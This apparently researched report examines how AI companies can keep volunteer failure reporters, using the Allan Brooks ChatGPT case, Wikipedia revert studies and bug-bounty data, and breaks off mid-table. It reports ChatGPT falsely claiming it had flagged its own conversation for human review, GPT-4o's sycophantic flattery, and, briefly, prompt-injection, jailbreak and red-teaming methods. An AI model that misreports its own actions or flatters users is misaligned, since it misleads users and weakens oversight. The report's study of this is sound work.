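# How AI companies can keep the volunteers who report safety failures

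## Who reports AI failures, and through which channels

AI companies test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards, but they learn of some failures only because someone outside the company reports them. That person may be a security researcher looking for weaknesses or an ordinary user complaining about a bad answer. Reports arrive through buttons in the product, web forms and support inboxes. They also come through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports, and red-teaming events, where participants deliberately try to make a system fail. Many reporters are volunteers. Most of them earn nothing and they can stop at any time, so how a company handles one report may decide whether the same person ever sends another. Most of what researchers know about keeping volunteers comes from outside AI, chiefly from Wikipedia and open-source software, where people have publicly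 accepted and rejected one another's work for more than twenty years.

### The course of a single report

A report can pass through eight stages. Someone notices a failure, finds a reporting channel (any way for an outsider to tell the company) and files a report. The company sorts the report (security teams call this triage), decides what to do, writes back and perhaps fixes the fault. Later, the reporter meets another failure and either reports it or doesn't. People can drop out at almost any stage, and the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, shows several of these points.

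In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT an idle question about pi. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), the chatbot's answers persuaded him over nearly three weeks that he had founded a new branch of mathematics, and that it could break the encryption banks and governments rely on. Brooks had doubts and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, but each time it said no. He also tried Google's chatbot, Gemini, which at first replied that the theory, if viable, would make him a modern Einstein. He learned that the odds of such a discovery were close to zero only on 24 May, when he asked Gemini again in neutral terms. A user who never makes a second check like this does not know there is anything to report, which may well be the most common reason failures this persuasive go unreported.

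Brooks then used ChatGPT as his reporting channel, telling it to report itself to OpenAI, the company that makes it. ChatGPT replied that it had done so. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, it also told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation awaited human review. None of this was true. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who made the study, found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to file reports since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Anyone who believed ChatGPT would have stopped there, thinking the company knew. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even many AI researchers did not know of the reporting channels OpenAI and Anthropic already offer.

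Brooks also filed a formal complaint with OpenAI. He got several automatic replies and then one from a support employee, which Milton quotes. The employee acknowledged the psychological impact and referred to "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler, as Nolan reports, judged the correspondence as a whole more harshly. He found that Brooks wrote to support repeatedly, describing the harm and enclosing excerpts, but the answers were largely generic or beside the point. Some offered advice on personalization settings, and support did not escalate the case to the Trust & Safety team. Both accounts can be true, since Brooks could have received one thoughtful reply among several poor ones. But even the thoughtful reply only acknowledged the problem, and neither journalist reports that OpenAI told Brooks what it had concluded about the fault or whether anyone would work on it.

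That summer OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5, and the company says it worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to cut improper responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Neither account links those changes to Brooks's complaint. Other users got a faster response in late April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter almost everyone. People complained on the social network X, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied publicly to one of them: "Yeah it glazes too much. Will fix." The company withdrew the update. It helped those users that everybody could see the failure. Crises like Brooks's are much less common. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people based on Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users.

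Instead of reporting again, Brooks took his evidence elsewhere. He posted his story in online AI communities, helped build a support group that had more than 200 members by January 2026, and sued OpenAI in November 2025. Few people have that much persistence or reason to persist. Someone with a smaller complaint who got the same string of automatic replies would more likely give up, and the company would never know what else that person might have reported.

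### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

Reporting channels differ in which kinds of problems they cover, and the four terms for these problems are easy to confuse. Longpre and colleagues, who built an open-source form for reporting AI failures, define a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This is the broadest term and requires neither malice nor actual harm. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* share a core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The main difference is that safety engineers use *hazard*, while security professionals use *vulnerability*, usually for threats to software.

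A single case can fall under several of these headings. ChatGPT's readiness to confirm a user's grandiose beliefs was a flaw before Brooks ever mentioned pi. His three weeks of delusion were an incident, and the same readiness remained a hazard for the next user. Was it a vulnerability as well? The form that Longpre and colleagues designed settles such matters with yes-or-no questions at the start. One asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, and Brooks could have answered yes. Another asks whether someone with bad intent could use it, and there he would probably have said no. (A third asks about child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime; a yes sends the reporter to the proper authorities.)

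In a different kind of case, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page sends the attacker its user's private files. The weakness that allows this is a vulnerability as soon as the attack works, and there is also an incident once someone loses files. The distinction matters because a channel that accepts only vulnerabilities has no obvious place for a report like Brooks's, however serious the harm.

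### The kinds of channel

The easiest way to report a failure is to press a button, such as the thumbs-down icon beneath ChatGPT's answers. Any user can press it, choose a reason and add an optional comment within seconds. The user can expect a brief on-screen thank-you and little else, with no case number to quote later.

Forms and inboxes require more from the reporter. OpenAI's Report Content form, one of 12 reporting systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues, is for safety incidents involving OpenAI's own products. It has between six and nine required fields and does not allow anonymous reports. Such a form does give the reporter room to explain what happened, which a button hardly does. But a person may not answer, as Brooks found when he complained to support.

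Bug bounties come from computer security, where companies have long paid outsiders for finding holes in software. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security holes. Any researcher can apply. OpenAI asks for demonstrations, not just descriptions. If a third party's text can hijack an AI agent, for example, the reporter must show that the attack succeeds at least half the time. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage the submissions and may pass a report from one programme to the other. Valid reports can earn a reward. Brooks's complaint would not have matched any of the listed categories, though OpenAI may consider, case by case, other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy.

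Other bounties admit only people the company has chosen. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns, on biological risks among other subjects. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets round a model's safeguards across many topics, here those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Applicants had to be experienced red teamers or show that they could find jailbreaks. Those selected got early access to an unreleased safety system, detailed instructions and feedback. When that round closed, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only programme and kept taking applications. It said the programme was invite-only "so we can respond to submissions with timely feedback". This suggests that staff time is scarce, and that experts the company has already picked are the most likely to get a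 prompt and informed answer.

Red-teaming events gather many testers for a limited period. In the spring of 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran an online contest, with the UK's AI Security Institute among its partners, in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. The organisers counted 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Because the organisers set the scenarios in advance, an event like this finds new ways to cause failures they had already anticipated. Participants learned whether each attempt had succeeded and were ranked on a leaderboard, and the best won money.

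Anyone can report a failure in any company's AI system to the AI Incident Database, which is independent of the companies. The form has seven required fields, and reporters don't have to give their names. If the editors accept a case, they publish a record of it, but they can't fix the product. Some incident records are created without anyone submitting a report. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) is an entry on Brooks in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Its summary is AI-generated and draws on a news article, so Brooks's experience reached a public register because he had talked to the press.

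### What the law requires

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendments, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, did not change them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A voluntary code of practice, published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds detail. Signatories agree to tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels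 they have. They must also send authorities a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm; the limit for serious harm to mental health is 15 days. The code lists user feedback, anonymous channels and bug bounties only as examples of ways to monitor a model. Its commitment on serious incidents does not oblige a company to reply to the person who reported one.

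### Why the evidence comes from Wikipedia and open source

AI companies keep their records of reports private, so outsiders cannot count how many reporters got an answer or how many reported again. Researchers who want such numbers turn to peer production, work done mostly by volunteers who choose their own tasks and review one another. On Wikipedia, almost anyone can edit almost any article, and any other editor can revert the edit by restoring an earlier version. In open-source software, a newcomer usually proposes a change through a pull request, which the project's maintainers discuss and then accept or close. The websites that host this work publicly log each contribution and response with a time and an account name. A researcher can therefore take everyone who made a first edit in a given month, group them by whether that edit was reverted, read what the reverting editors wrote, and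 calculate each group's retention, the share still active half a year later.

The method has limits, partly because the log tracks accounts rather than people, so someone who seems to have left may have returned under a new name. The log also does not record why anyone stopped. People who make poor first edits may be less committed to begin with and might have left whatever the response, so lower retention among reverted newcomers does not by itself prove that the reverts drove them away. To test this, researchers can compare similar edits that received different responses, and sometimes they can run an experiment. Outsiders cannot yet do either with the reports that AI companies receive.

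## Why rare failures need many different reporters

If a flaw shows up in one conversation out of ten, the company will hear about it whether or not any particular reporter stays. Losing a reporter matters more for rare failures, which come in two kinds. Some can affect anyone but seldom do, such as a garbled answer that turns up once in 100,000 conversations. Others are fairly common within a small group of users and never appear outside it. For example, people who write in a minority language may meet the same mistranslation every week while nobody else sees it. More reporters of any kind improve the odds of catching the first kind of failure, but only reporters who belong to the affected group, or who use the system as its members do, can catch the second.

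### The chance of at least one report

Suppose every conversation has the same small probability p of leading to a report, and that what happens in one conversation doesn't affect the others. A single conversation then yields no report with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all yield none with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In an invented example, a flaw appears in 1 of every 1,000 conversations among 1% of users, and never among the rest. The company has 5,000 reporters, of whom 50 belong to the affected group. Each reporter holds 100 conversations and reports a tenth of the flaws they meet. The 50 hold 5,000 conversations in total and meet the flaw about five times, so the company can expect half a report. In the formula, p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 5,000, which gives a 39% chance of at least one report. If 40 of the 50 quit, n drops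 to 1,000 and the chance falls to about 10%. Recruiting more people from outside the group would not raise it.

A flaw that can strike anyone behaves quite differently, even if it is just as rare overall, at 1 in 100,000 conversations:

| Reporters | Chance of a report: flaw that can strike anyone | Chance of a report: flaw confined to 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, including 50 from the group | 39% | 39% |
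| 4,960, including 10 from the group | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000, including 10 from the group | 63% | 10% |

Open recruitment would help a little, because some newcomers will happen to belong to the group. But if they resemble users at large, only one in a hundred will, and the company would need about 4,000 recruits to replace the 40 people it lost. It could gain more by getting its original 50 reporters to report more of the flaws they met. If they had reported half instead of a tenth, the chance of at least one report would have been 92%. All this assumes that the losses fall on a single group, and real losses may be spread more evenly. The formula also gives only the chance of at least one report, whereas a company may want to see a flaw recur before it acts.

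In practice p varies from one conversation to the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) allow for this by giving each query its own probability of setting off a bad behaviour. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They note that a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, and that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A reporter who sends such queries in everyday use may be more useful than thousands who don't.

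### What users found that audits had missed

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour by an algorithm while using it and looked into it themselves. One of the best known began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague whose face the call software had failed to recognise. Twitter automatically cropped pictures to make previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Thousands of people joined the discussion, many with tests of their own. One put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, a tester swapped the two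 men's ties and got McConnell again. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it, and it dropped the algorithm in May 2021.

A user had already complained about the same tool in January 2019, after it cropped the heads off two women in a news picture but kept those of two men. Hardly anyone took up the complaint, and nothing changed.

Other examples are closer to the flaw confined to one group. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in its image-captioning system, then learned after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. A computer engineer found that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people from certain countries, including Lebanon. A tester who couldn't read Persian would have seen nothing wrong with the English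 sentence. Shen and colleagues argue that formal auditors may lack the background to know where to look. The crowdworkers that auditors sometimes hire carry out set tasks instead of using the system for their own purposes.

Users are also sometimes wrong, or at least can't prove their claims. Small-business owners became convinced that Yelp, the review site, was hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Their complaints got a lot of publicity, but their lawsuits failed for lack of evidence. Guests on Booking.com got very little publicity, but they were right that the site would not let a hotel score below 2.5 out of 10, however badly they marked it. (Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.) Publicity was therefore a poor guide to whether a flaw was real, and someone still had to check. Shen and colleagues collected these cases by starting from prominent ones they knew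 and searching the news and social media for more, so the collection shows that users can find what audits miss, but not how often they do.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets about four cases to see who does the work in such audits. The first case was Twitter's cropping tool. The second was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their photographs. The third was Portrait AI, an app that redraws selfies as old paintings and tended to turn people of colour white. The fourth was the Apple Card, where a man reported a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand by what each contributed, then trained a classifier to label the rest.

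| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Supplied evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| Spread information or drew people in | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Gave social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacted, usually with emotion | 69% | 13% | 8% | under 1% |

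In every case, few people offered explanations, and most made one small contribution and left. Of the 10,160 people who took part in the Twitter cropping case, only about 6% posted more than once. Trained people did much of the sustained work in at least some cases. Seven of the ten most prolific posters about Twitter's cropping had a technical or research background, compared with one of the ten for Portrait AI. Publicity also mattered. After celebrities took up the Apple Card complaint, New York's financial regulator began investigating within days, although the regulator eventually found no unlawful discrimination. No celebrities took up the Portrait AI complaint and few news articles covered it, and the developer added an apology to the app's description without fixing the fault.

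A crowd of people who each post once can get results only because everyone sees what the others have tried. The person who thought of swapping the ties didn't need to have found the original fault. In a company's private inbox, reporters can't see each other's reports, so they can't build on them unless staff connect them. Each reporter therefore has to do more alone, and the company loses more when a capable one leaves.

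Research on chatbots and image generators has produced similar findings about who notices which harms. *WeAudit* (2025), which presents a tool for auditing image generators, cites four earlier works that found users often discover harmful biases that expert auditors miss. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) mentions stereotyped pictures of non-Western cultures among the harms that user audits have exposed. It also warns that existing audits, including those by users, can miss harms that arise from one person's interactions with a system that adapts to them. The user may be the only witness to such a harm and still not recognise it. Allan Brooks, for example, did not recognise his for nearly three weeks. These findings are good reason to think that people's backgrounds affect what they find, but they don't measure the effect. Measuring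 it would require giving people of different backgrounds the same system and counting what each group missed.

### Whether a few experts could find nearly everything

Browser security, which has better data on this question than AI does, suggests that a handful of skilled testers would not be enough. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined more than 31,000 valid security reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. If a few experts could find nearly everything, they should keep finding the same flaws, but only about 9% of the flaws in publicly released versions had a second, independent finder. That figure somewhat understates the overlap, because developers fixed a fifth of all flaws within five days, leaving little time for anyone else to find them. Duplicates also typically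 earn no reward, so bug hunters have little reason to file one knowingly. Even so, the types of flaw that outsiders reported differed significantly from those that internal teams found.

*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium alone, separated the flaws that Google's staff found by hand from those its automated tools found. Outsiders supplied 45% of the valid reports, the tools 35% and staff 20%. Each source tended to find different kinds of flaws. In public releases, one common class of memory error made up 43% of staff reports, 30% of the tools' reports and 22% of outsiders' reports, while outsiders reported relatively more flaws in the user interface. More staff of the same kind would presumably have found more memory errors.

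Outsiders run dry as well. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounties on the platform HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a launch and then fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since the launch. On that curve, the rate in week 100 is about 16% of the rate in week one. Each hunter found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Rewards for later finds rose, but the chance of making another fell faster, so hunters did better by moving to a new bounty. How many bugs a programme collected depended mainly on how many hunters had joined, and a programme with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many bugs. (Part of that may simply reflect popular products, which attract more hunters and may also have more bugs to find.)

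Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to focus on recruiting people new to a programme rather than on keeping those who have already done well. This conflicts with the view that AI companies should put retention first. But reports to existing bounties fell whenever new ones opened, so exhausted ideas don't explain all of the decline. Bug hunters also differ from people who report AI failures. A bug hunter searches one piece of software on purpose, whereas an ordinary user meets flaws in passing, and new models and new uses keep producing more of them. A company should keep recruiting, especially people unlike its current reporters, but it will gain little if those people are the first to leave.

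There is less evidence from AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 students two 12-minute attempts to make a shopping chatbot fail, one with AI assistance and one without, in varying order. Without assistance, the students collectively tried every type of attack on the researchers' list, but only two tried to extract private data. A random group of ten students from that class would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of those two. Experts know more types of attack than novices, so the result is better evidence against a small panel than against a skilled one. The best argument for skill comes from OpenAI, where only the company's own experts sensed trouble before one of its worst-received updates.

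### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The fault was not rare, and OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how it still got through. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff experts who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but the experts were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than its experts' unease and launched the update.

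The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes the result as excessively fawning replies, even where nothing called for agreement. OpenAI itself listed more worrying behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday, which took about a day.

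Users had also unknowingly helped to cause the problem. During training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards answers that score well. The update added a new part to the score, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test also counted such ratings, so a preference for flattery could influence both the training and the test used to check it.

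More testers would therefore not have been enough. A thumbs-up records only that one person liked one answer at one moment, and another million would have given the same result. The few people who could explain what bothered them were more useful, but OpenAI had no established way to weigh their comments against favourable metrics. It has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra test phase for some updates, in which volunteer users give direct feedback before release.

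### Whether automated testing makes volunteers unnecessary

The best case for doing without volunteers is a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. Before releasing a new model, the company has it respond to real past conversations, with identifying details removed, instead of written test questions. AlgeriaTech News reports that 1.3 million conversations were used. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models; AlgeriaTech News reports 54% for standard benchmarks. The method also found "calculator hacking", a kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that traditional testing had missed.

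Volunteers can't cover as many conversations as this method can. The invented flaw that 50 reporters had a 39% chance of reporting occurs once in 100,000 conversations overall. In 1.3 million representative conversations it would appear about 13 times, and the chance that it wouldn't appear is roughly two in a million. But a person or an automated reviewer then has to recognise those 13 answers as failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* states that the method largely reduces the problem of coverage to replaying enough conversations and having a sensitive enough way to find misbehaviour in them. The published results cover 20 categories of bad behaviour, and the search for new categories was limited to misaligned behaviours, such as lying about the use of tools. An automated reviewer might well catch condolences that come out as congratulations, but it is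 less likely to detect that a polite-looking answer insults a particular community, or that advice which sounded sensible went badly a week later.

Past conversations also under-represent any group that tends to refuse OpenAI permission to use its data, because the company replays only conversations from users who allow it. They also miss new uses that people find for a model after its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This supports watching models in real use, but it doesn't show that outsiders must do the watching, since OpenAI found these failures internally.

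Forecasting has a similar limit. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, and for misuse their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A company could use this method to learn that a behaviour it has not seen in testing will probably appear after release. But it must already have a description of the behaviour and queries like those users will send. If nobody at the company has thought about the needs of a small group of users, it will have neither for that group until one of them complains.

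AI can also help human testers instead of replacing them. When Park and colleagues gave their students an AI system that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Individual students tried a wider range of attacks, although half the class had no successes in either condition. The class as a whole found no new types of failure with the AI's help. This is only limited evidence that such help doesn't uncover new types, because the researchers counted types from a fixed list and couldn't count any outside it.

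The AI's help reduced variety. Six students described how its suggestions had steered their thinking, and one reported starting to write prompts "that followed a similar style". The students also rarely disagreed with the AI about what had gone wrong. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, though only 51 exchanges counted as successful attacks. In 264 of the 275, the student recorded the same type of failure. If reporters take both their ideas and their judgments from the same system, even thousands of them could send a company much the same reports.

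## What rejection does to a contributor

Every reporting channel has to reject some reports. A report may be mistaken, repeat something the company already knows, or fall outside the channel's scope (the published rules on which flaws it accepts). If rejection makes people less likely to report again, the company may miss flaws they would have reported later. Most of the evidence on whether rejection has this effect comes from Wikipedia and open-source projects.

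### Three forms of rejection

A rejection is any decision not to accept a contribution, and it feels different depending on when it comes. Most Wikipedia edits appear as soon as they are saved. If another editor objects and reverts an edit, its author sees published work disappear. Some language editions instead hold newcomers' edits until a trusted editor has reviewed them, so ordinary readers never see the rejected ones. In open-source software, contributions wait as pull requests, and maintainers close the ones they don't want.

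A report to an AI company most resembles a pull request. When staff close it as invalid, duplicate or out of scope, the public sees no change. "Invalid" means the reporter was wrong, but a duplicate may be an excellent report of a real flaw that somebody else reported first. An out-of-scope report can also describe serious harm, as Allan Brooks's would have if he had sent one to OpenAI's safety bounty.

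### Reverted editors on Wikipedia

*Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) sampled 400,000 edits made by registered users of the English Wikipedia up to January 2010, half of which other editors had reverted. Each edit came from a different person, so a few prolific editors could not dominate the results. The paper excluded edits that its software classed as vandalism and edits that people had reverted themselves. Even with these exclusions, reverts were very common, with nearly 900,000 in 2009 alone.

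In the week after the sampled edit, unreverted editors were more active than in the week before, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while reverted editors were less active, by about 0.1. Some of the reverted editors had left altogether. The researchers counted an editor as surviving if he or she was still editing at least eight weeks after the sampled edit. In their logistic regression, the coefficient for being reverted was −0.681, which means that reverted editors had about half the odds of surviving that otherwise similar unreverted editors had.

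Such coefficients are logarithms, so a revert multiplies the odds of surviving by e^−0.681, or about 0.51. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 60 of every 100 comparable editors would normally survive, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A revert cuts those odds to about 0.76, or 43 survivors in 100.

"Comparable" here means that the regression controlled for the editor's time on Wikipedia, the number of words the edit added and removed, how well established the removed words were, whether the edit was itself a revert, and whether someone later restored the version it had created. It did not control for how good the edit was or how much its author wanted to stay.

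After a revert, editors with more than a year's experience returned to the activity level of their unreverted peers within two weeks, but those with less than a month's experience took more than four. People reverted by a newcomer recovered within two weeks, whereas people reverted by an experienced editor had not recovered when the four weeks of observation ended, and they were less likely to keep editing. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl suggest that experienced editors may be worse at keeping up the morale of the people they revert, or better at recognising unconstructive editors and driving them away. The first would harm Wikipedia and the second would help it, but the data fit both explanations.

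The odds that a contributor kept editing were about 17% higher after a revert by someone without an account than after one by a registered editor, perhaps because people take a stranger's verdict less seriously than one that seems to come from the community.

### How the people who stayed improved

The study is often remembered for these losses. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), for example, cites it as showing that reverts by experienced editors reduced newcomer retention "even when reverts were justified". But Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl did not judge which reverts were justified, and they drew a more favourable conclusion about reverting as a whole.

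Reverted editors who kept editing had a smaller share of their later edits reverted. That share fell immediately by about four percentage points, from an underlying rate of 11%, while it rose among editors who had not been reverted. The reverted editors may have been doing better work or just being more cautious. There was some sign of caution, since they changed 75 to 100 fewer words per edit than the comparison group and, from the second week, avoided removing well-established text.

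To test whether reverted editors had only become more cautious, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl multiplied the number of words an editor added by the number of later revisions in which those words survived. Timid editing would score poorly on this measure because it adds little. In the 176,438 sampled edits with data on how long words lasted, reverted editors gained more than unreverted ones, and the gain was large enough to outweigh the work lost from those who left. The researchers therefore judged the net effect of reverts on Wikipedia to be positive. The editors who benefited were mainly those who had not been very productive before. Newcomers were the most likely to leave, but they also seemed to learn the most if they stayed.

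The net figure has two limitations. It covers only the four weeks after the edit, but someone who leaves may be gone for years. It also counts one editor's words as a replacement for another's, which is reasonable when the aim is a longer and better encyclopedia. This works less well for a reporting channel, because when one of the 50 people who might encounter a particular flaw gives up, better reports from people outside that group don't replace what that person might have reported.

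Part of the improvement might also be people returning to their usual quality of work. They tend to get reverted during a bad patch, and bad patches usually end whether or not anybody intervenes. The researchers left the reverted edit out of the "before" figures, but that only partly solves the problem.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) deals with the problem more directly. It studies the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, and moderators remove comments that break the rules, such as rude ones. It found that users broke the rules more and more often before a removal and less often afterwards. That pattern would also appear if people lost their tempers, posted something awful and then calmed down by themselves.

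The researchers got around this by using the moderators' delays. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime, after breaking the rules but before facing any consequence. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. They then subtracted the change over the same interval in a matched user who had also posted an offending comment, but whose removal came slightly later. The remaining change could not be due to cooling off, because both users had had the same time to cool off.

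The removal reduced further rule-breaking, both in 775 matched pairs commenting in other discussions and in 1,139 pairs in the discussion where the offence took place. There was no evidence that it reduced swearing, made users more persuasive or changed how engaged they were. So there is fairly good evidence that rejection can teach people to follow rules, at least in their next comment, but much less that it improves their work in other ways. ChangeMyView's moderators also usually told users which rule they had broken and how to appeal, which gave them something to learn from.

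This design applies only to people who stayed. Users who had a comment removed left the forum somewhat more often than other members, even after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for users' earlier activity. The researchers do not claim that the removals caused the departures.

### Whether they would have left anyway

Their caution is justified, because people whose work gets rejected differ from other people in ways that also affect whether they stay. Suppose there are 1,000 newcomers, and rejection has no effect on any of them. Half are committed. They read the instructions first, so reviewers reject only 10% of them, and 50% stay. The other half are casual visitors. Reviewers reject 30% of them, and only 10% stay.

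| | Committed | Casual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Rejected and stayed | 25 | 15 | 40 (20%) |
| Accepted | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Accepted and stayed | 225 | 35 | 260 (32.5%) |

Within each type, rejected and accepted newcomers stay at the same rate. Yet in the group as a whole, rejection appears to cut the odds of staying to 52% of what they were, close to the 51% that Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl found among real editors. Selection alone could therefore produce a coefficient of that size, and controlling for experience does little to rule this out because newcomers have none. Their result may still reflect a real effect, and it would be surprising if losing an afternoon's work had no effect on anyone.

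Contributors' commitment does seem to show early. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) reports a controlled experiment on 27 Wikipedias with a start page that offered newcomers suitable tasks. The page made no difference to retention, which was strongly correlated with how active people were on their first day. It also didn't change the share of newcomers' work that other editors rejected, so the experiment couldn't show how fewer rejections would affect retention. Rejection may explain some of the difference in first-day activity, since newcomers whose edits are reverted within minutes may stop immediately.

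### Good-faith newcomers and the tools that rejected them

One remedy is to compare only people who were trying to help. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) does this to explain why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia, after years of growth, peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Later newcomers may have been worse editors, in which case more rejections would be a sign that review was working.

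The researchers took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they read everything each newcomer did in their first editing session and sorted the newcomers into four types. Vandals meant to offend, bad-faith editors did damage for fun, good-faith editors tried to help but didn't succeed, and "golden" editors made valuable contributions. The software hid the dates so that raters couldn't favour one period over another. Raters often disagreed about the four types, but 93.6% of ratings matched the group's view on whether a newcomer was at least acting in good faith. The researchers called the good-faith and golden editors "desirable newcomers".

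Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. A drop in the quality of newcomers does not explain these changes, because the share who were desirable fell earlier, from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, and then held fairly steady.

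These percentages come from about 80 desirable newcomers in each half-year, so reverts rose from roughly five people to 14. Even if every newcomer reverted in the first session left at once, those reverts would explain only about a quarter of the fall in survival. In that case, all the survivors of early 2006 came from the other 93.9%, who must have survived at a rate of 27.3%. If that rate had held a year later, when 18.2% were reverted, overall survival would have been 22.3% rather than 11.7%. Deleted articles and later reverts may have added to the drop. But in the researchers' regression, survival still fell from year to year after they allowed for rejection, so something else also contributed.

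The regression is more informative about individuals. Exponentiating its coefficients gives the factor by which each kind of rejection multiplied a newcomer's odds of surviving:

| What happened in the first session | All newcomers | Desirable newcomers only |
|---|---|---|
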